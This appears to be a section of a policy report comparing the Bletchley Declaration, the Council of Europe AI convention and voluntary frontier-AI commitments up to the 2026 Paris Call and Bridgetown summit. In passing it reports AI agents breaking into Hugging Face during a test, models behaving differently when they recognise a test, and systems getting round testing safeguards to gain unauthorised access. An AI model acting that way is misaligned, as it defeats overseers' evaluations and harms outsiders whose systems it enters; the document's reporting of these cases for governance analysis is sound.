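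Miotti and Amodei disagree mainly about whether careful work can make very powerful AI safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says it can, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He also thinks Anthropic's attempt to set a good example by staying at the front pushes its rivals to race faster. A slower race would only delay the disaster if Amodei is wrong about safety, but a permanent ban would needlessly give up enormous benefits if he is right. Pacing also requires governments to agree on how to measure progress, and the Center for American Progress notes that the employees' statement left its mechanisms undefined.

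Roberts and colleagues would put less weight on any single agreement. They recommend strengthening the "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no central authority. Existing bodies would share information, agree on who does what and settle conflicts between their rules. An expert body would give them common goals, and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, could do this for economic and social questions until a better body existed. If talks stalled in one forum, they could continue in another, and a mistake in one body's rules wouldn't bind all the others. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that participants could shirk or break their promises.

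Roberts and colleagues take climate policy as their model. After the Copenhagen conference of 2009 failed to produce a strong global deal, governments turned to action by many different bodies. The comparison works for incident reports and shared tests, because each country's contribution is useful even when others do nothing. It works much less well for a dangerous release, which one careless participant can cause. Overlapping institutions would probably help governments understand frontier AI much better, but they couldn't be relied on to stop a single developer that wanted to go ahead. Stopping that developer would take firm commitments from a much smaller group of states, and they suggest that agreement between China, the European Union and the United States might be enough to deal with the main risks.

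## What makes an agreement legally binding: the Bletchley Declaration and the Council of Europe convention compared

The Bletchley Declaration is a political promise with no legal force, though governments sometimes keep such promises. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, wrote its 2024 convention on AI as a binding treaty. Neither text obliges a government to make frontier developers do anything in particular. A binding successor to Bletchley would need both legal force and definite duties. Governments could easily agree on one without the other, and they sometimes sign treaties that change almost nothing they do.

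### What counts as a treaty

Article 2(1)(a) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a treaty as a written international agreement between states that is "governed by international law", "whatever its particular designation". A document's title therefore doesn't determine whether it is a treaty. Britain and China called their 1984 agreement on Hong Kong a Joint Declaration, but it required ratification and they registered it with the United Nations as a treaty. The UK government called the Bletchley text a "landmark agreement" in its summary of the summit, but this doesn't make it a treaty. The definition mentions only states, though organisations such as the European Union can make treaties too.

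In practice, an agreement is "governed by international law" if the governments intended it to create legal rights and duties between them, not just to record a shared policy. A state that breaks a treaty must stop and make good the harm it has caused, and the states it has wronged may suspend some of their own duties towards it. Ignoring a political declaration doesn't break the law, though it may lose the state goodwill.

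A binding agreement can still be hard to enforce. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, can hear a case only if both sides consent, and many treaties provide for no court.

The ICJ has several times decided whether an informal text was binding. In May 1975 the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey issued an unsigned communiqué stating that the court should resolve their dispute over the continental shelf of the Aegean Sea. Greece later brought the case by itself and cited the communiqué as Turkey's consent. In *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* (1978), the judges accepted that a communiqué could be a binding agreement. But after examining this one's wording and the circumstances in which the two leaders had drawn it up, including Turkey's preference for going to court jointly, they concluded that Turkey hadn't agreed to let Greece sue alone.

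The court reached the opposite conclusion in *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994). The foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia had signed the minutes of a meeting in Doha in December 1990. Under the minutes, Saudi Arabia had until May 1991 to settle a territorial dispute between Qatar and Bahrain, after which the two states could take it to the court. Bahrain's minister said he had meant only to record a political understanding. The court held that the minutes bound Bahrain regardless of what he had intended, because they listed commitments his government had accepted.

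A state can even bind itself through a public promise, without an agreement. In 1974 the French president and his ministers announced that France would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere after that year's series. Australia and New Zealand had already sued France, and the International Court of Justice ruled in *Nuclear Tests* (1974) that the announcements were binding because France had made them publicly and intended to commit itself. No other state had to accept the promise or give anything in return. But the court also held that such promises should be read narrowly because they limit a state's freedom.

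A chamber of the court narrowed the idea further in 1986, in a border case between Burkina Faso and Mali. Mali's president had told a journalist that his government would accept a mediation commission's decision even if it put the frontier through Mali's capital. The chamber refused to treat the remark as binding because Mali and Burkina Faso could have signed an ordinary agreement, while France had been addressing the whole world and had no other practical way to commit itself.

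### Why the Bletchley Declaration is not a treaty

Most of the countries that matter to frontier AI back the declaration. The list in the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes the United States, China, the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, as well as three African countries (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda). New Zealand joined in October 2024, bringing the total to 29 countries and the EU. Russia isn't on the list, and neither is Taiwan, despite its chip factories.

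In the Bletchley Declaration, governments mostly "affirm", "recognise", "welcome" and "encourage". They come closest to a promise when they "resolve" to do something. The word "shall", which British officials normally reserve for treaties, never appears. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in total.

| Subject | Wording | What a government could do without contradicting it |
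|---|---|---|
| Frontier risks | "resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation" and "as appropriate act" | Decide that no action is appropriate |
| National policy | "our approaches may differ based on national circumstances" | Pass no law |
| Companies | "encourage all relevant actors to provide context-appropriate transparency" | Leave disclosure to each company |
| Research | "resolve to support an internationally inclusive network of scientific research" | Contribute very little |
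| Next meeting | "look forward to meeting again in 2024" | Stay away |

It's hard to see how a government could break the declaration. Suppose an endorser abolished its AI safety institute and told its developers to release whatever they liked. Other governments could fairly accuse it of ignoring the spirit of Bletchley, but they couldn't point to any sentence requiring it to have an institute or test anything. It could answer them simply by saying that its national circumstances were different.

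The Bletchley Declaration gives developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful AI systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including through testing and evaluations, but no government undertakes to make them do so. An agreement between states can't normally bind a company directly, so a treaty with the same aim would have to oblige each government to impose duties on developers under its own law.

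The declaration also lacks the clauses that usually end a treaty. It has no signatures, no ratification requirement and no date of entry into force. It names no depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the original and records who has joined. It also creates no secretariat and sets no penalty for breaking it.

These gaps do not show on their own that the declaration is non-binding. The Doha minutes had no secretariat, penalty or ratification requirement, and they still bound Bahrain. But the minutes set a deadline and fixed what the parties could do after it, and nothing in the declaration is as definite. Britain also published the declaration as a "policy paper", which supports reading it as a political commitment rather than a legal one.

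The *Nuclear Tests* ruling does not turn the declaration into 30 separate promises either. France had said exactly what it would stop doing and when. The governments at Bletchley named nothing specific that they would do or stop doing. They were already negotiating a common text together, so they could have started work on a treaty if they had wanted one.

### How a non-binding text can harden

Some non-binding texts acquire legal force later. The best-known example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. It was a statement of principles and bound nobody. Governments later wrote most of its contents into two treaties, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights. They adopted both treaties in 1966, and these entered into force in 1976.

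Lawyers widely regard some of the rules in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as the ban on torture, as customary international law, which binds states even if they haven't signed a treaty on the subject. A US appeals court relied partly on the declaration in *Filártiga v. Peña-Irala* (1980), when it ruled that torture by officials violates customary law. But the declaration as a whole hasn't become binding this way. In 2004 the US Supreme Court noted that it doesn't impose legal obligations by itself.

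The Bletchley Declaration is unlikely to become customary international law. A custom forms when states generally follow a practice and believe that the law requires it. In *North Sea Continental Shelf* (1969), the ICJ accepted that a custom could form quickly, but only if the practice was extensive and virtually uniform and included the states that the rule specially affected. For frontier AI, those states would surely include the United States and China, whose rules so far have little in common. The governments also expressly kept the freedom to differ from one another, so they will find it hard to claim that they follow the declaration because the law requires it.

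A later treaty is a more likely route, and the declaration has already had a little influence on one. According to the explanatory report to the Council of Europe's AI convention (Council of Europe, 2024), elements of the Bletchley Declaration inspired the negotiations. If a term in the convention were unclear, a court might look to the declaration as background, but it couldn't use it to add a duty that the negotiators had left out.

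Schwab and colleagues describe another possibility, which Hodes (2026) calls "convergence through practice". Companies and governments that keep voluntary commitments may gradually adopt the same assessment methods and technical standards, until the market expects them and they work much like regulation. This could change what developers do long before any treaty does. But if a developer ignored these standards, it would be taking a commercial risk, and its government would not have broken a promise to anyone.

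Turning a declaration into binding law also takes time. The two treaties based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights entered into force 28 years after it was adopted. States that want binding limits on frontier AI within a few years will have to negotiate them deliberately.

### What the Council of Europe convention requires

The Council of Europe began work on an AI treaty in 2019, adopted the text in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The Council describes it as the first legally binding international treaty in the field. All 46 member states took part in the negotiations, along with the European Union and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada and Japan. Schwab and colleagues point out that five of the eleven were Latin American and that none came from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia, which means China was absent.

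The convention (Council of Europe, 2024) easily meets the test for a treaty. Its articles set out what each party "shall" do, and its final clauses cover signature, ratification, entry into force, amendment and withdrawal. The Council's Secretary General is the depositary.

The convention aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout its "lifecycle", from design to retirement. Parties must take measures on subjects such as discrimination, privacy, transparency and remedies for people harmed by AI. According to the explanatory report, the negotiators intended parties to apply their existing human rights obligations to AI, not to take on new ones.

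#### Exclusions and the choice on private actors

Article 3 determines how much of the Council of Europe convention applies to frontier developers. Each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, a party need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It must declare whether it will do this by applying the convention's main chapters to these actors or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it can change its declaration at any time.

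Norway has chosen to apply the convention's main chapters to private actors, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The European Union declared that it would apply the chapters to private actors through its AI Act, so the convention adds little for a developer that must already comply with the Act.

The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* criticises the choice as a "get-out clause" for the private sector. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, writes of exemptions for most private-sector activities and expects them to limit the convention's effectiveness. "Exemption" is slightly too strong, because under the explanatory report a party must take measures to address the risks from private companies and not merely acknowledge them, although those measures can be voluntary.

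Suppose Britain ratified the convention, chose "other appropriate measures" and pointed to its AI Security Institute's voluntary tests. Britain could reasonably argue that it had complied, though critics could argue that voluntary tests don't adequately address the risks. The treaty would then bind Britain without placing any new legal duty on Google DeepMind.

Article 3 also contains three exclusions. The convention doesn't cover matters of national defence. A party doesn't have to apply it to activities that protect its national security, as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The explanatory report states that this exemption applies whoever carries out the activity, including a private company, but that the convention still covers a dual-use system if somebody intends to use it for something other than national security.

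The remaining exclusion covers research and development on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer that kept a dangerous model in the laboratory might therefore escape the convention's main duties, as it might the AI Act's. The exclusion would probably not cover tests like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because a test that lets agents act on outsiders' systems can easily interfere with people's privacy. If OpenAI later offered the model to customers, its design and development would in principle have to comply too, according to the explanatory report, but someone might already have stolen the model by then.

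#### Article 16 and the Conference of the Parties

Article 16 comes closest to a general safety rule. Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Those measures must account for the severity and likelihood of harm, continue throughout a system's life, and include monitoring and documentation. They must require testing before first use and after significant changes, but only "where appropriate". Each party must also consider whether it needs to ban or suspend particular uses of AI.

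A pathogen attack would violate the right to life, so a party could reasonably read Article 16 as covering severe misuse of a frontier model, but the convention does not require parties to do anything specific about that risk. It contains no compute threshold and does not mention general-purpose models, the security of model weights or loss of control. Parties must "adopt or maintain" measures, and according to the explanatory report, maintaining an existing law can be enough. The measures can even be non-binding guidance.

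Once the convention is in force, representatives of the parties will meet as the Conference of the Parties. The conference can make recommendations on how to interpret and apply the convention, consider amendments and help to settle disputes. Each party must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference cannot inspect data centres or fine anyone. Parties that disagree must negotiate or find another peaceful way to settle the dispute.

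Article 26 of the Council of Europe convention gives more of the supervision to national bodies. Each party must have at least one body with the independence, powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance. This could improve supervision in a country that has no such body, although the convention doesn't specify which powers are necessary.

In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova concludes from the negotiation documents that governments lowered the level of protection as talks went on. But Hoxtell thinks the convention's broad principles and technological neutrality make it more robust. A text with no FLOP figure can't become outdated in the way Ball fears, and a broad duty is easier for governments with different legal systems to accept.

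### Signatures, ratifications and entry into force

A state must ratify the convention, not just sign it, to become a party. Once five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, a three-month waiting period begins. The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after that period ends.

The European Union ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). On 23 October, the status list in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* showed 21 signatories: fifteen Council members, including Britain, Norway and Ukraine; five other states (the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Uruguay); and the EU, the only one that had ratified. Because the EU isn't a Council member, its ratification counts towards the five needed for the convention to enter into force,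 but not towards the three that must come from Council members.

The convention is therefore not in force in early December 2026. Even if four more signatories, including three Council members, had ratified on 24 October, the waiting period would have lasted until 24 January 2027 and the convention would have taken effect on 1 February. The Council's overview already lists the European Union as a party, but strictly speaking the EU has only consented to become one, because a treaty binds nobody until it is in force.

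The one duty signatories have in the meantime comes from Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, which bars them from doing anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless they have made clear that they won't join. This is a weak restraint, because a signatory that passed no AI law would still comply. Doing nothing before the convention takes effect doesn't stop anyone from carrying it out later.

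*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (Portfolio, 2026) reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the Council of Europe convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of hard law, but so far it works mainly as a signal. A government that signs can tell voters and allies that it supports the first binding AI treaty, without having to change its laws yet. The article suggests that ratification has been slow because domestic approval takes longer than signing, and because some governments may be wary of a conference that could gradually develop common expectations of them.

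### Obligation, precision and delegation

Much of what makes an agreement strong or weak is separate from whether it is binding. In *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), the political scientists Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane and colleagues proposed measuring international agreements on three scales. Obligation is how far the text legally commits states. Precision is how clearly it defines what they must do. Delegation is how much authority states give to outsiders, such as courts or international organisations, to interpret and apply the rules and settle disputes. An agreement can be high on one scale and low on the others.

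On these scales, the two texts differ mostly in obligation. The EU's AI Act is a useful comparison, although it is legislation, not a treaty.

| | Bletchley Declaration | Council of Europe convention, once in force | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | None in law | High for public authorities; weaker for private developers | High |
| Precision | Low: names areas of risk but no specific action | Low: lists kinds of measures and lets parties choose; a few firm deadlines | Fairly high: a 10²⁵ FLOP presumption, listed duties and maximum fines |
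| Delegation | None | Low: recommendations from the parties' own conference | High: the Commission can investigate and fine, and EU courts can review its decisions |

The convention's score for precision is debatable because some articles are more definite than others. The deadline for a party's first report is clear, but *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention*, by the British barristers' group Doughty Street Chambers, finds that the language is largely that of "encouragement and promotion" rather than precisely drawn legal rights. Delegation is low because the Conference of the Parties consists of the governments whose conduct it reviews. The national oversight bodies are supposed to be independent, but each government sets up its own.

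Binding texts also tend to be less precise in national law. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, three quarters of the binding instruments relevant to general-purpose AI didn't define the term. Definitions were more common in guidance and strategy documents. Governments may find it easier to accept a text that is vague or non-binding than one that is both precise and binding.

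Even a vague duty has some value, because a government can't drop it as freely as President Trump dropped the American reporting rules. If the convention were in force and the European Union repealed the risk duties in its AI Act, it would have to replace them or explain to the other parties why no measures were necessary. This would make careless repeal more awkward, but it would do little to stop a government determined to deregulate, which could also leave the convention with about three months' notice.

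The convention could also serve as a base for stricter rules, as the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer did. In that 1985 treaty, governments committed mainly to research, cooperation and unspecified "appropriate measures". Two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which set deadlines for cutting production of ozone-depleting chemicals. The AI convention's preamble likewise provides for further instruments on specific issues, so its parties could negotiate one on frontier models.

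That instrument would have to cover subjects that the convention now leaves out, including defence, much of national security and models still in the laboratory. It would also have trouble including China, which endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on the same terms as everyone else. Under Article 31, a country that is outside the Council and didn't help negotiate the convention can join only by invitation once the convention is in force, and every existing party must consent, so any one of them could keep China out.

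## What the voluntary agreements since Bletchley have achieved

The Council of Europe began work on its convention in 2019, and seven years later the convention still binds nobody. Governments and companies have made voluntary agreements on frontier AI much faster. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), the legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal argue that states often have good reasons to choose soft law, even when they could negotiate something stronger. (They use the term broadly and would include a vague treaty.) Applied to frontier AI, their reasons suggest four claims:

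1. Governments can agree quickly, because they don't have to wait for parliaments to ratify anything.
2. Rivals will join, because they give up little control over their own policy.
3. Participants can learn from early attempts and improve on them without amending a treaty.
4. More participants can take part, including companies, which can't normally be parties to a treaty.

The three years since Bletchley provide some evidence on each claim, and also on whether anyone keeps promises of this kind.

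### The summits from Seoul to New Delhi

The claim about speed has the most support. Britain announced the Bletchley summit in June 2023 and had its declaration five months later. In May 2024 Britain and South Korea held a second summit in Seoul, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later.

Governments have been slower to do what they agreed. In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union said they would define thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, but the Paris statement contained no thresholds. In the text published by Digital Watch, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, governments merely "note the voluntary commitments" made at Bletchley and Seoul. Olson, in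 *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, complains that the 799-word statement was mostly about economic opportunities. She wanted governments to turn the companies' promises into requirements and set a deadline for binding international law.

The United States and Britain declined to sign the agreement at the Paris AI summit, for nearly opposite reasons. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that Vice President JD Vance warned against over-regulation, while Britain found the text too vague on global governance and thought it avoided questions of national security. Evidently, a government can reject even a non-binding agreement because the political burden is too great or because the text is too weak to be worth signing.

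India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and the United States, Britain and China all endorsed its declaration. Some frontier companies also promised to share aggregated data on how people use their models and to test those models in more languages. Both commitments are useful, particularly for countries whose languages developers have neglected, but they have little to do with pathogens or loss of control. Switzerland is due to host the following summit in Geneva in 2027.

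| Summit text | Backers | United States | China | What it added on severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Shared recognition of severe misuse and loss of control |
| Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | A plan to propose risk thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | No | Yes | Almost nothing |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Very little |

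Membership roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, as Abbott and Snidal would expect, but the texts covered severe risks less and less. The United States and China both backed the first and last texts, neither of which obliged them to do anything specific. So the record supports the claims about rivals and wide membership only for texts that require very little.

### Testing before release, and shared research

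At Bletchley, ten governments and the European Union, but not China, also agreed with leading companies that governments should help to test new models before release. The agreement set no deadline and didn't say which models a company had to hand over. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the companies had yet to give Britain's institute access before release. Access improved later that year, when the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before their release.

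This is probably the most valuable result of the voluntary agreements, because no government had previously examined a frontier model while its developer could still change it. But the companies chose when to cooperate. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and publishing its safety information weeks later. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. No court or agency was responsible for deciding who was right, and the Seoul text allows companies to withhold commercially sensitive information, so both sides could defend their reading.

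The institutes formed an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members included Kenya and the European Union but not China. They have since tested the same models together and learned that small differences in how two institutes set up a test can produce different results, which matters for any law that would require such tests. The network can't require companies to take part. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

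The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio leads, has given governments a common account of the evidence. Experts nominated by about 30 countries advised on the first full edition, published in January 2025. The 2026 edition reported problems that few people were discussing at Bletchley, such as models that behave differently when they recognise a test. The report makes no policy recommendations, so governments can accept its findings without acting on them. Bengio told Time that the United States, which had backed the 2025 edition, declined to back the 2026 edition.

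All this supports the claim about learning, at least for scientists and testers. It's much less clear that governments have used what they learned to write better promises, since the Paris and New Delhi texts were weaker on severe risks than the Seoul ones.

### How well companies have kept their promises

The Seoul commitments are unusually specific for soft law. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, explaining how it would assess severe risks and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level, which the company sets itself.

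By the end of 2025, according to METR, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. That is a fairly poor result for a promise that required only a document. It also slightly overstates the summit's effect, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before they signed. Nine of the other 17 companies published one. Some of those nine might have done so anyway, but it seems unlikely that so many finished around the same deadline by coincidence.

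In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies quantified the risk they would tolerate or specified a capability at which they would stop development. A low score doesn't always mean a broken promise, because the criteria go beyond what the companies agreed to in Seoul. But without a stated stopping point, outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept its promise to stop.

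Jennifer Wang and colleagues tested an earlier set of promises more directly in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Sixteen companies had made eight commitments to the Biden administration, on subjects such as outside testing and security. The researchers broke each commitment down into specific actions and looked for public evidence that the companies had taken them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero.

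A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it gets the same zero as one that leaves them exposed, and there are good reasons not to describe security in detail. The study measures only the compliance that the public can see, and companies may have done more. The lack of public evidence is still a serious problem for a voluntary promise, since public pressure is the main thing that would make a company keep it.

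The Future of Life Institute, the group behind the open letter against superintelligence, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades companies on what they do as well as what they publish. For the December 2025 edition, its staff collected evidence on 35 indicators from public sources and a company survey, and eight outside experts graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five, including Meta and xAI, got a D or D−. No company got above a D for its plans to control AI as capable as humans. The institute campaigns for stricter rules and chose the indicators, so the grades are less neutral than a count of published frameworks. The ranking is more informative than the letter grades, and it suggests that voluntary promises have had the least effect on companies that were already less careful.

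That is a bad pattern for a weakest-link task such as preventing a dangerous release.

The best argument for the Seoul commitments may be the legislation that followed. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which is close to what the companies had promised in Seoul. Several of them had already met this duty, so the companies could hardly call it impossible. It's hard to prove that the California law would have been different without the Seoul commitments, but defenders of soft law hope that companies will try out rules voluntarily and legislators will then enact the parts that work.

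### Anthropic's pause pledge

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic dropped this promise in a new version of the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

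Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if less careful developers carried on and set the pace. It also separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should adopt, and committed to publishing regular reports on the risks from its models. The argument has some force. By the same reasoning, in the game between two states, each does better to race if the other is racing. A company that stopped alone would also lose much of its influence over how others develop AI.

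The pressure from competitors was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause is only useful if it still holds when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. Other companies and governments could not rely on Anthropic's promise, because Anthropic could change it without anyone's consent. No one had the authority to rule on whether the change was compatible with what Anthropic had promised in Seoul.

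A law wouldn't necessarily have prevented this, because California's SB 53, which was already in force, also lets developers weaken their own frameworks. To make a pause pledge reliable, a government would have to set the condition for pausing and have the power to order the pause.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The United Nations includes more countries than any of the summits did and has more formal procedures. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, for governments and others, and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and assess evidence, but they don't tell governments which policies to adopt. The Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

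The first Global Dialogue, a forum for discussion with no power to adopt rules, took place in Geneva in July 2026. The panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), and Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged experts at frontier companies and safety institutes to work with the panel. Their cooperation matters because the panel can't compel a company to give it information.

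The panel overlaps with Bengio's report, which began more than two years earlier, but the panel has a mandate from a body where every country has a vote, including the many that weren't invited to Bletchley. That could make its findings harder for governments to dismiss as the views of a few rich countries, though the country with the most advanced models still doesn't support it.

### The Call for Control

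On the day the panel's brief came out, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a much more pointed text. The signatories of the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warn that AI systems have recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They make three requests:

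- Companies should write transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts who have enough access.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

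The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) overstates this by describing it as a demand for binding safety measures. The word "mandatory" appears in a request to companies about their own protocols, so a company could make testing compulsory for its staff and drop the rule later, much as Anthropic dropped its pledge. The signatories ask governments only to "explore" an institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the signatories also left the thresholds undefined.

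Press counts of the signatories differ. The Finnish presidency's original list has 22 names, representing 20 countries (Finland has two names) and the European Commission, whose president, Ursula von der Leyen, is listed. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not France, the United States, China, Britain, Japan or India. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. By late November the total had risen to 32 states and the Commission, according to the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, cited in HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

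Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objects that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing European law and laws against hacking, with prison sentences or fines in the billions. He is right that governments shouldn't wait, and they can enforce existing laws while they negotiate. But prosecutors usually act after the damage is done, and neither the EU nor the United States can regulate what a Chinese developer does in its own laboratory.

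### The Paris Call and the Bridgetown summit

France brought governments and companies together on 9 November 2026 for a more detailed declaration, the Paris Call for AI safety and security. Its signatories cite the Call for Control as part of the groundwork. The text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including four that were not on the original list in September: Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone. It doesn't propose an international institution. The signatories commit to sharing information on incidents and to early warning systems, but they leave open whether this needs a new mechanism for cooperation.

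The Paris Call contains some promises that earlier texts lacked. Developers commit to being able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, stages that the Council of Europe convention and the EU's AI Act mostly leave out. The signatories will publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format, and governments will give whistleblowers confidential channels. Other promises are looser. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a company that allows little outside testing today could plausibly continue to do so.

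Even the wording of the Paris call isn't settled. The version published by the Dutch and French governments includes verification among the urgent priorities (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves verification out and lists one company, Sakana AI, that the Dutch list omits. A treaty's depositary would have to resolve a discrepancy like this, but a declaration can exist in two versions because nobody will go to court over it.

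OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the declaration, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, the law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau supports everything in the text but thinks it will fail without follow-up by regulators. Two weeks later, President Macron told a UN summit that companies should have to accept the principles to gain access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. The EU could impose such a condition by law, and the commitments would then no longer be voluntary for companies selling there.

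That UN summit, which Guterres and Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados hosted in Bridgetown on 23 November, was the next test of the Call for Control. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the meeting had heeded the call. Guterres asked states to begin discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework and, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), to develop it within a year with independent oversight. But Gill had explained beforehand that the framework would help countries build their own safety systems and would not be a treaty or a regulation. To show the need for such help, he cited a World Bank report that counts 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones.

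The summit's organisers hadn't planned a negotiated outcome. Its Call to Action urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. At the General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But two months after the Call for Control, the UN's main proposal was another voluntary framework, and governments hadn't yet begun negotiating it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold governments to the one-year deadline.

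## What a binding agreement would oblige states to do

A binding successor to the Bletchley Declaration would have to replace its loose wording with duties that each government carries out under its own law. Negotiators could choose among at least six duties, listed from lightest to heaviest with an illustrative clause for each.

| Duty | Possible treaty clause | Bletchley wording it would replace |
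|---|---|---|
| Report incidents | "Each party shall require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and shall inform the other parties." | "encourage all relevant actors to provide context-appropriate transparency" |
| Evaluate independently | "Each party shall ensure that independent experts test every covered model before release, with access to its weights." | Developers' "particularly strong responsibility" for safety |
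| License | "No party shall let a developer train or release a covered model until a regulator has accepted its safety case." | "our approaches may differ based on national circumstances" |
| Pause | "Each party shall halt work on any model that crosses an agreed risk threshold until its regulator confirms that the danger has passed." | "as appropriate act" |
| Cap compute | "No party shall conduct or permit a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP." | "resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation" |
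| Prohibit | "No party shall develop superintelligence, or permit anyone in its jurisdiction to do so." | None; the declaration only recognises possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |

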